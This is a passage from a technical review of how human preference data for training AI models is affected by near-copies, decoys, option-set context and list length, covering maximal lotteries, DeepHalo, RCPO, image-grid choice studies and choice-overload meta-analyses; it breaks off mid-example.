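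Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three groups of raters with different interests. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score at first, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, the scores hardly changed. Like the Oppenheimer experiment, this test used one prompt and simulated raters. The researchers also caution that ordinary answers to such a prompt might not fall into groups this distinct.

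The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may score as similar on a crude measure, although raters would judge them very differently. The proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, which again requires deciding what counts as similar.

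Some training methods are sensitive even to near-copies that no rater has seen. Inclusive learning, a method meant to reproduce the range of preferences in a population, uses the language model's own probability of writing a response as its score. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one idea and 40 per cent prefer another, and each idea has 10 possible wordings. Xu and colleagues show that the trained model would express the first idea 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If the second idea had 100 wordings, the figure would fall to 15/115, or 13 per cent, because training would still make each wording of the first idea only 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour length.

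### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists have an older answer to copied candidates, which is to choose a probability distribution over the options instead of scoring them. To find a maximal lottery, take the margin for each pair, meaning the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. If M is the table of these margins, a distribution p is a maximal lottery when

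pᵀ M q ≥ 0 for every other distribution q.

This means that if one response is drawn from p and another from q, people will on average prefer the one from p at least as often as the one from q. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability.

P, Q and R form a cycle, so none of them beats both others. P beats Q by 28 percentage points, Q beats R by 28, and R beats P by 10. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P and R get about 42.5 per cent each and Q gets about 15. If the developer adds an exact copy of R, the two copies share R's 42.5 per cent and nothing else changes.

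Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, targets this distribution. In the version they used, the language model produces several responses to a prompt, and the reward for each is the average probability that people prefer it to the others. As the model improves, each response is therefore compared with better ones.

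In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters and then asked it to name its favourite colour. Three of every five voters ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. After standard training, the model nearly always answered "red", although a majority preferred blue to each of the other colours. Without green as an option, it answered "blue". The model trained towards a maximal lottery answered "blue" in both cases. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time.

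Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a failure of standard training to satisfy IIA, meaning Arrow's voting condition. Xu and colleagues use the same name for the condition on choice probabilities, and they object that standard training assumes it.

It is debatable whether "blue" is the better answer, since two of the five voters rank it last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking by average win rate favours compromises like red, which critics call bland. They also report a theoretical result that when raters' choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case shortfall from the best possible average satisfaction is at least about twice as large with standard training as with Nash learning.

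Maximal lotteries also have practical drawbacks. Users may get different answers to the same question by chance, and R, which had the lowest average win rate, would appear 42.5 per cent of the time. Training also needs a prediction for every pair of responses, so eight responses to a prompt would require 28 comparisons, while a reward model would need only eight scores. In the colour experiment, the researchers could look up each comparison in the data because there were only three answers. For open-ended text, a developer would need another model to predict the preferences, and that model would make errors.

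The protection also covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however close it is to the original. For example, if people split evenly between A and B, any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. If the developer then adds a reworded A that 50.1 per cent of people prefer to each of them, the reworded version gets all the probability.

Neither maximal lotteries nor the similarity weights help when a developer has recorded only the favourite from each larger set. In the three-response example, pairing winners with losers makes B appear to beat both A and A2 by 40 to 30. A maximal lottery based on those pairs would always pick B. The similarity weights multiply both sides of each comparison by the same amount, so the ratio would stay at 40 to 30.

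## Reward and choice models that take the whole option set into account

DeepHalo is a neural network that predicts choices. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it lets an option's score depend on the other options in the set. Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) keeps one score per response but trains a language model directly on people's favourites or rankings from larger sets. Their developers have not tested either method on human choices between AI outputs.

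### How DeepHalo divides up a score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from a formula that can represent any pattern of choices. The utility of option j, meaning its score within a particular option set S, is

u(j | S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

The first term, v(j), depends only on j. The first sum adds the effect of each other option k in the set, the second adds the effect of each pair of others, and so on up to the effect of all the others together. These utilities replace the usual scores in the logit formula. If every term after v(j) is zero, this is the ordinary logit model and IIA holds.

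In this formula, the attraction effect is a positive v(j; k) when k is a decoy for j. When k is a near-copy of j, v(j; k) is negative. Zhang and colleagues represent the compromise effect as a positive v(j; k, l), where k and l are the extremes on either side of j.

Suppose A and B both have a utility of 0 when raters see only those two. Decoy D has a utility of −3 and adds 0.5 to A. With all three on the screen,

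P(A) = exp(0.5) / [exp(0.5) + exp(0) + exp(−3)] = 1.65 / 2.70 ≈ 61%.

| Option set | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | |
| A, B and D | 61% | 37% | 2% |

A's share has risen by 11 percentage points, which breaks regularity. Because D gets so few votes, it would break regularity by adding anything more than about 0.05 to A.

An ordinary logit model trained only on the set of three would fit these shares perfectly. Its quality score for A would be 0.5 higher than for B, so it would predict that A wins 62 per cent of the time in a pair. The true figure is 50 per cent, and the developer could not detect the error from the model's fit.

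### How the network limits the interactions

DeepHalo calculates the effects from a description of each option, such as a hotel's price and star rating:

1. A small network, the same for every option, turns each description into a list of numbers.
2. The first layer averages information from these lists across the whole set.
3. It multiplies the averages by numbers calculated from each option's own original list, and adds the result to that option's list.
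4. Each further layer does the same with the updated lists.
5. A weighted sum of each option's final list gives its utility.

After one layer, each product combines an option with one other, so other options can only have an effect individually. The second layer averages lists that already contain these products, so pairs can also have an effect. Each added layer raises the maximum group size by one, so the developer sets this limit by choosing the number of layers. In a variant that squares the numbers, each layer after the first doubles the limit. Strictly, the limit holds only among sets of the same size, because averaging gives each option less weight in a larger set.

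In DeepHalo, the order in which the options appear does not affect their utilities. The model therefore cannot represent a tendency to favour whatever is at the top of the screen unless the developer includes each option's position in its description.

### Earlier models and the number of parameters

The formula goes back to work on market shares by Batsell and Polking (1985), as Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) explain in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. Tversky and Simonson (1993) proposed instead that the option set changes how much weight people give to each attribute, and they had to specify those changes by hand. Seshadri and colleagues learn the effects from data but keep only v(j) and the effect of each other option individually.

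They do this because the number of parameters grows quickly. With n options in the whole pool, the logit model has n − 1 free parameters, theirs has n(n − 1) − 1, and a model that lets every group of options have its own effect has (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

| Options in the pool | Logit | With effects of single others | With effects of pairs too | With effects of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
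| 9 | 8 | 71 | 287 | 1,793 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 3,609 | 9,437,185 |

Most AI responses are new, so a model with a separate parameter for each option would be of little use for them. Models that describe options by their attributes avoid this problem. In the model from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), the average attributes of the set shift the weight on each attribute. For example, brevity might count for more when most of the responses are long.

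Pfannschmidt and colleagues proposed two neural networks. The first scores an option against each of the others separately and averages the results. In their illustration, option a scores 1.1 to b's 0.8 when the third option is c, but 0.7 to b's 0.9 when it is d. This network leaves out the joint effects of two or more other options. The second network averages the other options into a summary and scores the option against it. It can represent joint effects but mixes them together, and Zhang and colleagues designed DeepHalo to keep them separate.

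### Why the option sets have to vary

We need choices from both the pair and the set of three to tell whether A's lead of 0.5 comes from quality or from D. The log-odds of A against B are 0 in the pair and 0.5 in the set of three, so adding D shifted them by 0.5. These choices still don't show whether D made A more attractive or the other two options less attractive, because adding 0.5 to A would produce the same shares as subtracting 0.5 from both B and D.

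Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can never determine the parameters of their model, whether the sets are all pairs, the format most developers use, or all sets of four. Choices from every possible set of two different sizes are enough if at least one size is neither two nor the whole pool. With a pool of nine responses, all the pairs and all the sets of three would be enough, but all the pairs plus the full set of nine would not, because they supply only 44 independent choice frequencies for 71 parameters.

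A model can still predict well without this variation. Seshadri and colleagues used data in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. Their model predicted the picks better than a logit model, but many different sets of parameters would have fitted equally well, so they had to add a penalty for large values to settle on one. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on synthetic choices from sets of 15 options. Deeper networks fitted these choices better, but with only one set size, the good fit does not show that DeepHalo had separated context from quality.

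The option sets must also vary for reasons unrelated to the choosers' tastes. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25 per cent of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75 per cent of the time. No one chooses a fish, and offering one doesn't change anyone's preference between the dog and the cat. But three-quarters of the dog people see a set that includes a fish, while only a quarter of the cat people do. The dog's share is therefore 50 per cent in sets without a fish and 70 per cent in sets with one. This looks like a violation of regularity, and DeepHalo would learn it as an effect of the fish on the dog's appeal.

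An AI system that tailors its suggestions to each user could create the same illusion. Randomising the option sets prevents it. If the developer has only existing data, Tomlinson and colleagues suggest including people's characteristics in the model or giving more weight to choices from sets that the person was unlikely to see. Both require the developer to know enough about the users.

### DeepHalo on hotel and travel data

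Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on five datasets of real choices. The table gives each model's loss on choices not used in training. Lower is better, and a loss 0.01 lower means that the model gave about 1 per cent more probability to the options people chose.

| Choices | Logit | Best rival | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms at one hotel | 0.774 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| Trips to shops, San Francisco | 1.726 | 1.552 | 1.526 |
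| Trips to work, San Francisco | 0.948 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| Trips in London | 0.864 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Hotels on Expedia | 2.624 | 2.534 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo had the lowest loss every time, though its lead over the best rival was small. Much of its larger lead over the logit model did not come from modeling context. On the London trips, the logit model's top prediction was correct 64 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a neural network that scores each option by itself and 76 per cent for DeepHalo. On the shopping trips, a model that assumes a mixture of people with different fixed tastes achieved more than four-fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit model. The hotel result also somewhat favors DeepHalo, because Zhang and colleagues picked that hotel from five after seeing that context effects were more pronounced there.

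The San Francisco results are weak evidence of context effects for another reason. The datasets list options inferred from each person's circumstances. They include walking only for trips under four miles, for example, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Tomlinson and colleagues found that adding context effects to a logit model greatly improved its fit to both datasets. Once they included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement was no longer significant for trips to work (p = 0.08) or to shops (p = 0.36). The apparent context effects may therefore reflect differences between the travellers who had different options.

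Context effects on Expedia remained significant after the same check, but the available characteristics, such as the number of children in the party, are weak predictors of someone's taste in hotels. When Tomlinson and colleagues reweighted the data to account for which hotels each person was likely to see, the effects involving price shrank but did not disappear.

Any context effects in these data seem fairly simple. On the shopping trips, a DeepHalo model limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted the training data almost as well as one without the limit (1.534 against 1.533). A developer could probably start with one or two layers.

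### Training a language model on favourites and rankings

Tang and Feng presented RCPO at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Like direct preference optimisation, their method has no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely training has made it:

score = c × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model),

where c is a constant that the developer sets. Training adjusts the language model until these scores explain the recorded choices as well as possible. What counts as explaining them depends on the choice model, and Tang and Feng tried two.

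The first is the logit model. It uses the ordinary logit formula when people pick one favourite from a larger set. When people rank only their k favourites (a top-k ranking), it uses the Plackett–Luce formula and stops after k choices. Both versions keep independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

The second, called Mallows-RMJ, assumes that each prompt has one underlying ranking of the responses, which people follow imperfectly. If d responses in a set of n rank above response y, the probability of choosing y is

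P(y | S) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹),

where φ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when people agree more. Suppose φ is 0.5 and A ranks above B. People then choose A from the pair 67 per cent of the time. If the developer adds a response that ranks between them, A gets 57 per cent, the new response 29 and B 14. The ratio of A to B has risen from 2:1 to 4:1, which violates IIA.

But this does not help with decoys. D ranks below both A and B, so adding it leaves their ratio unchanged, and no added response can raise another's share. Training on favourites alone would still put B ahead in the earlier example with a near-copy of A. In general, RCPO allows the option set to affect choices only through the responses' scores, so two poor responses with the same score must have the same effect, even if one is a decoy for A and the other for B.

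To test the method, Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and used an existing reward model to rank the responses to each prompt. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on these rankings. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained model's answers over those of an older version of GPT-4 on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

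| Method and training data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation, all pairs from the top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Logit, favourite of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Logit, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
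| Mallows-RMJ, favourite of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Tang and Feng conclude that training directly on rankings works better than reducing them to pairs. But Mallows-RMJ beat direct preference optimisation by 8.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval when both used the same best-against-worst pairs, and using the top two of five answers added another 4.3, so most of the improvement came from changing the formula rather than from using larger sets. Adjusting for answer length cuts the best method's lead over direct preference optimisation from 12.8 points to 0.7. When GPT-5 mini judged Arena-Hard instead, the lead disappeared (25.8 per cent against 25.9).

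The experiment also doesn't test the problem that context-dependent models are meant to solve. The reward model scored each response separately, so a response's score could not depend on the other responses. Human rankings of the same five responses might contain context effects, and it is unclear how well RCPO would handle them.

### Which score should guide training

Suppose a developer has varied the option sets and found that 0.5 of A's lead came from D. The natural score for training the language model is v(A), the part that belongs to A itself, but choices alone cannot determine it because people always choose from at least two options. Estimating v(A) requires an extra assumption, such as that certain effects add up to zero across the pool. The same response could then get a different v in a different pool.

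Using the score from a specific comparison is safer. A and B are equal when compared as a pair, so they should get equal rewards. With many responses, the developer could predict how each would do against a fixed group of reference responses, taken one at a time. The results would still depend on that group, but not on what else was on a rater's screen.

The full utility, including the 0.5, helps predict which option people will pick from a menu. An image generator that always shows four pictures might have a reason to use it. But a chatbot usually shows one answer, and someone who sees only A doesn't benefit from how good it looks next to D.

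Removing the effect of D can also be a mistake. Suppose the question is about a medicine, and D is a clumsy answer that mentions a dangerous interaction with another drug. A mentions it too, but B does not. Raters who see D may notice B's omission and become less likely to choose B, much as translators judged errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. DeepHalo could estimate the same 0.5 for this D as for a decoy that only made A look better. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need other evidence, such as a pharmacist's check of A and B.

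## Choosing from a grid of eight designs

Image generators such as Midjourney show people several pictures at once. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, argue that this format draws people towards the designs nearest the middle of the set, and more strongly when the set is varied. If so, offering bolder alternatives would lead people to choose more cautiously. Chen and Jiao's figures don't establish that variety strengthens the effect, because the less varied sets contained extra middle designs that they didn't count.

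### Posters from sparse to busy

The participants were 50 people aged 18 to 35, and 60 per cent had some design training. They chose among posters, which Chen and Jiao made by hand because the output of image generators varies too unpredictably for a controlled comparison. For each of eight themes, Chen and Jiao arranged posters on a style scale from −3 (sparse and minimal) to +3 (dense, colourful and busy). Three independent raters checked the order. Each theme supplied two sets of eight posters. The labels 0 and 0′ stand for two similar designs at the centre of the scale.

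| Set | Positions of the eight posters |
|---|---|
| Varied | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0′, +1, +2, +3 |
| Similar | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0′, +1, +1 |

Participants saw each set as a two-row grid of randomly placed posters and had to look at it for at least five seconds before answering. They picked the design they liked most in one half of the session, and the one they would use to represent the set's overall style in the other. Chen and Jiao counted how often people chose either of two centre posters, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance.

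| Question | Varied sets | Similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Which design do you like most? | 56% | 34% |
| Which design represents the set? | 66% | 38% |

Both differences are statistically significant. The second question asks for a typical poster, so choosing a centre poster is sensible and not a sign of bias. The preference for the centre is more surprising in the first question, which is closer to what users of an image generator do.

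### Ensemble perception

Chen and Jiao's explanation is ensemble perception, the ability to grasp the average of a group of things without studying each one. Khayat, Pavlovskaya and Hochstein tested this ability in *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception* (2023), using circles of different sizes, lines at different angles and discs of different brightness. For example, participants saw eight circles and then had to say which of two test circles had been among them. They tended to pick the one closer to the average size, even if it had never appeared. Chen and Jiao suggest that people looking at a grid of posters form a similar average, which influences what they like. They expect the average to stand out more when the posters are varied.

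Ensemble perception alone doesn't explain why people would prefer designs near the centre. If it makes every poster seem closer to the average than it is, the extreme posters will look less extreme, but that only makes the posters seem more alike. People would also have to like a design more because it is typical of the set.

The limited evidence on liking, however, suggests that people can rate one picture without being influenced by another beside it. In *Tracking two pleasures*, Brielmann and Pelli (2020) showed 25 students two pictures side by side for a fifth of a second and asked how much pleasure one of them had given. The ratings were close to those the students gave when they saw the same picture alone, with no detectable pull towards the other picture. A grid of eight could still have an effect that a pair does not. The expectation about variety is also doubtful, at least for size.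 *The Effect of Size Statistics of the Background Texture* reports that the amount of variation among background elements had no effect on how large a disc looked, and cites earlier studies in which people averaged varied sizes as well as they averaged similar ones.

Chen and Jiao also asked people why they had picked each poster. The answers were similar for centre posters and others. For centre posters, 46 per cent said "more attractive" and 29 per cent said "more creative", compared with 43 and 33 per cent for the others. Chen and Jiao take this as a sign that the average influences people without their knowledge, but people who simply liked the centre posters best would have given the same answers.

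### The two posters left out of the count

The similar sets had four posters at the centre of the scale, but Chen and Jiao counted only two of them, to match the number in the varied sets. If people picked the other two just as often, they chose a centre poster 68 per cent of the time in the similar sets, compared with 56 per cent in the varied sets.

The difference also disappears under a less generous assumption. The six uncounted posters in each similar set shared 66 per cent of the choices, an average of 11 per cent each. If the two uncounted centre posters were average among these six, the centre's total was 34 + 22 = 56 per cent, the same as in the varied sets. The total was lower only if people chose these two less often than the posters one step from the centre.

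The totals also need to be compared with chance, because centre posters made up half of each similar set but only a quarter of each varied one. The 68 per cent share in the similar sets is 1.4 times what chance would produce, and the 56 per cent share in the varied sets is 2.2 times. Relative to chance, people probably did favour the centre more in the varied sets. But this may be because very sparse and very busy posters are less attractive. Each varied set included four of these, whereas the other posters in a similar set were close copies of the centre ones.

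The logit choice model can reproduce both of the published percentages without any context effect. Suppose that a centre poster has a weight (the exponential of its score) of 1, a poster one step away has 0.47, and a poster two or three steps away has 0.16. The two counted posters would then receive

similar sets: 2 / (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.47) = 34%

varied sets: 2 / (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.47 + 4 × 0.16) = 56%.

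A good fit is easy to get with two weights to adjust and only two percentages to match, so it doesn't rule out a context effect. But the weights are plausible, since they fall steadily with distance from the centre, and each poster keeps the same weight in both kinds of set. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that people's liking for a poster depended on what else was in the grid.

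People sometimes avoid designs because they are unusual. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best drone from sets of AI-generated designs. Students who saw only pictures strongly preferred symmetrical drones with all their propellers level with the body. They chose unusual drones more often when they had performance figures, but the increase was smaller if they also saw the pictures. They may have doubted that an odd-looking drone would fly well, a concern that doesn't apply to posters. The simplest check for the posters would be to have other people rate each one alone. If the extreme posters scored lower, that would be enough to explain their low share of choices from the grid.

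### How to isolate a compromise effect

Chen and Jiao acknowledge that a compromise effect could also have produced their results. Testing for one requires showing the same design as the middle option in one set and as an extreme in another, as Simonson did with calculators. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) illustrates the effect with four products ordered by price and quality.

The posters at −3, −1, +1 and +3 could replace the four products. Half the participants would choose from the first three and half from the last three. The top two rows of the table use the weights from the calculation above, and the bottom two are invented to show what a compromise effect would look like.

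| Pattern and set | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context effect, first set | 14% | 43% | 43% | |
| No context effect, second set | | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Compromise effect, first set | 14% | 53% | 33% | |
| Compromise effect, second set | | 33% | 53% | 14% |

The key comparison is between the posters at −1 and +1, which appear in both sets. The logit model predicts the same ratio of choices between them in each set, however much people dislike the posters at −3 and +3. A general dislike of extremes therefore cannot reverse which of the two is chosen more often.

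Differences in taste can't produce a false compromise effect either. Someone who likes busy posters will choose +1 from the first set, where it is the busiest, and +3 from the second. This lowers the share of people choosing +1 when it becomes the middle option, which is the opposite of a compromise effect. The test could therefore miss a weak compromise effect, but a clear positive result would be convincing.

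A positive result still wouldn't show why people preferred the middle poster. They might have considered it a safe choice, or ensemble perception might have drawn them to the average, which is the same poster in these sets. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding posters at one end of the scale, which would move the average but not the midpoint. But the added posters would take votes from similar ones, so the analysis would have to account for that.

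### Free, paid and advertising-funded AI services

Companies that sell AI services offer a simpler kind of middle option. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) asked 306 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. Some chose between a free plan with an older, more limited model and a $20 subscription. Others could also choose a free, ad-supported plan with the latest model.

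| Plan | Two plans offered | Three plans offered |
|---|---|---|
| Free, older model | 66% | 18% |
| Free with advertisements, latest model | | 70% |
| $20 subscription, latest model | 34% | 12% |

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla interpret the 70 per cent as a compromise effect. But the middle plan was the one they added, so nobody was offered it as an extreme option, and it may have been popular because it offered the latest model for free. If adding it had changed how people compared the original two plans, the ratio of free users to subscribers should have changed. It fell from about 2.0 to about 1.6, which could easily be due to chance. The logit model can therefore also explain these results.

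Their second study, with 302 people, added another middle plan, which cost $10 and also had advertisements. Despite being in the middle, it received an average desirability rating of 35, compared with 45 to 53 for the other three plans. Only 30 per cent of people preferred the free plan with advertisements this time. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla had predicted that a second middle option would make the decision harder and so weaken the compromise effect among paying subscribers, and the subscribers did rate the $20 plan well above the rest. But the free plan with advertisements had also become less attractive, because the advertisements now interrupted people after every search and the plan no longer included early access to new features. The second study also asked people to rate the plans rather than choose one, so its results are hard to compare with those of the first.

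Even a well-designed study of subscription plans would be weak evidence about how people choose from a grid of pictures. Each plan lists its price and features, so anyone can see which one is in the middle. Existing subscribers also compare the plans with their current one and may be reluctant to give anything up. In a grid of generated pictures, people have to judge by eye which pictures fall between the others. A picture may be in the middle for colour but at an extreme for layout, so two people may disagree about which picture is the compromise.

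### Remedies for image grids

Chen and Jiao suggest that image tools could make extreme designs larger, put borders round them, move them to a separate "explore further" panel, or show the options a few at a time. They tested none of these changes. They placed the posters at random in every set and conclude that this alone does not remove the preference for the centre, but they had no fixed layout to compare it with.

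Larger pictures and borders might well lead people to pick more extreme designs. That may suit a tool for exploring ideas, though if people dislike the extremes, it will steer them towards pictures they enjoy less. It is a poor idea when collecting training data, because votes attracted by the border would raise the reward model's score for the picture itself. A separate panel, however, would leave the main grid full of similar designs, which would split the vote as the centre posters probably did.

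Random placement still helps because it stops any one design from always benefiting from a favoured spot. It matters even more when a model does the choosing. *When the Judge Acts (2026)* asked Qwen, a model that can read images, to pick one picture from a pool for each of 300 prompts. When the same pictures were shown in three different orders, Qwen's choice changed for 60 per cent of the prompts. With the original order, its choice was a picture people had rated below the pool's average in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a random choice. A developer can show a model each pool in several orders and combine the answers, but a person would soon tire of this and might remember earlier picks.

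Showing options one at a time has had drawbacks in other settings. In laboratory and field experiments, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, found that people who saw their options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice and less committed to it than people who saw them all together. A review by Basu and Savani (2019), *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously*, concludes that seeing options together encourages people to compare them and focus on their differences, rather than consider each one as a whole, as they are encouraged to do when they see options in sequence.

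Sequential display might not prevent averaging. Khayat and colleagues also showed their eight shapes one after another, for a tenth of a second each, and people's answers leaned towards the average at least as much as when the shapes appeared together. Someone browsing posters would look at each for much longer, so this is only a hint. But if ensemble perception causes the preference for the centre, as Chen and Jiao believe, their remedy of showing designs one at a time might not work.

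Earlier pictures can also affect how people judge later ones. Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, had students choose the more beautiful of two average paintings. The students then compared the winner with more beautiful paintings and the loser with less beautiful ones. Those who mostly picked the more beautiful paintings in these comparisons were more likely to switch their choice when they saw the original pair again than students who had seen unrelated pairs in between. *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits* describes a similar contrast effect in ratings, which tend to shift away from the rating of the previous picture. Showing designs one at a time may therefore replace the influence of neighbouring designs with the influence of earlier ones.

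Near-copies are easier to deal with, because a developer can remove them before anyone sees the grid. *The urban right to AI (2026)*, a project on the design of public spaces, generated 20 images for each prompt and kept four for people to judge. Its procedure starts with the image least similar to the others on average, then repeatedly adds the image that least resembles any already chosen. This should reduce vote-splitting, but it favours unusual images from the first step and may leave out the most typical one. If people like typical images best, as they may have with the posters, their favourite might never appear in the grid. Starting with the most typical image and then adding dissimilar ones would avoid this.

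## Longer lists, from six jams to sixty ChatGPT recommendations

After removing near-copies from a grid, a developer still has to decide how many pictures to keep. The best-known argument for a short list comes from a Silicon Valley supermarket, where shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams were ten times as likely to buy one as those who stopped at a display of 24. Many later experiments found nothing similar, and *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported that people responded well to 60 suggestions from a chatbot. The researchers measured different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

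### Jam, chocolates and essays

For *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table near a supermarket entrance with either six or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand.

| Shoppers | 6 jams | 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the table | 40% | 60% |
| Bought jam, of those who stopped | 30% | 3% |
| Bought jam, of all who walked past | 12% | 2% |

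The larger display attracted more people, some of whom may have been curious but never likely to buy. This could explain part of the fall from 30 to 3 per cent, but not the bottom row, which includes the shoppers who didn't stop.

In another study, 67 people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those with six. Only 12 per cent of the people with 30 options accepted a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48 per cent of those with six. Iyengar and Lepper also found that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Of the three studies, this may be the closest to rating AI outputs, since developers worry more about careless judgments than about whether raters enjoy the task.

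Researchers have suggested several reasons for these results. As a list grows, its best options become more alike, so picking any one of them is harder to justify. Comparing the options takes longer, and people may expect more from the one they choose. But a longer list is more likely to contain something that suits each person, and shops that cut their ranges have often seen sales fall or stay the same.

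### An average near zero

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants, in which the short lists averaged seven options and the long ones 34. To compare the experiments, they divided the difference in people's responses between short and long lists by the standard deviation of those responses. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. The effect was 0.77 in the jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study, both large effects.

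The average effect across all 63 comparisons was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Scheibehenne had earlier repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Attempts to repeat the chocolate study, with chocolates and with jelly beans, had also failed to reproduce its result. Comparisons published in journals showed more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to accept positive results.

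The effects varied more than chance would explain. The estimated standard deviation between studies was about 0.35, so the true effect in a given setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.7. Much of this variation came from a few experiments with very large effects in either direction.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then looked for features that might explain the differences. People who already had clear preferences or knew the product well did better with longer lists. People also ate more when they had more varieties, so long lists can look good in studies that measure consumption. The effect did not detectably differ between real and hypothetical choices, or between studies that measured satisfaction and those that measured the share of people who chose something. The length of the longer list did not predict the effect either, which counts against any universal limit on how many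 options people can handle.

### When a longer list does harm

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) published a second meta-analysis, covering 99 experiments. They identified four conditions that make overload more likely, which Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, summarise as follows:

- The decision is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The options are complex or hard to compare.
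- People are unsure what they want, perhaps because they don't know how to weigh many attributes against one another.
- People have a goal that makes choosing less worthwhile, as when they are not really committed to buying anything.

Several experiments in the 2010 review changed such a condition while keeping the product the same. The table shows their effects on the same scale as before.

| Choice | Condition and effect | Contrasting condition and effect |
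|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Ideal chocolate in mind: −0.36 | No ideal in mind: 0.72 |
| Pencils | One attribute described: −0.12 | Six attributes: 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four attributes described: −0.28 | Nine attributes: 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |
| Jelly beans | Decide whether to buy, then pick: −0.67 | Pick, then decide whether to buy: 0.22 |

The two meta-analyses can therefore both be right. The first row's average of 0.18 describes neither group of people. The average over 50 experiments likewise depends on how many of them happened to study people with firm preferences. Both reviews found that preferences matter. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not test most of the other conditions statistically, because too few studies had varied them, so they discussed those studies one by one.

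The four conditions may still be less reliable than they look. Some comparisons in the table rely on very small samples, with only 21 people in each of the two time-pressure groups. Journals may also prefer papers in which overload depends on a condition, as they seem to have preferred papers that found overload.

Raters who rank nine long chatbot responses meet several of these conditions. The responses differ in many ways, and the raters may be working quickly and often have no prior view of what the answer should be. Someone who asks an image generator for a specific logo can more easily scan a long list for what they had in mind. Asking raters for reasons could make overload worse. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment on charities in which overload appeared when people knew they would have to justify their choice. Having to justify a choice also strengthened the attraction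 effect among Simonson's students.

### Why counting refusals can hide overload

Many experimenters measure overload by counting how often people choose nothing or keep a default option they already have. They report overload only if this happens more often with the long list than with the short one. Dean and colleagues argue that this test misses a lot of overload, because people who aren't overloaded should do this much less often when the list is longer.

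They illustrate this with the jam study. Suppose each jam appeals to a shopper with the same probability p, whatever the shopper thinks of the others. If 12 per cent of passers-by buy from six jams, then

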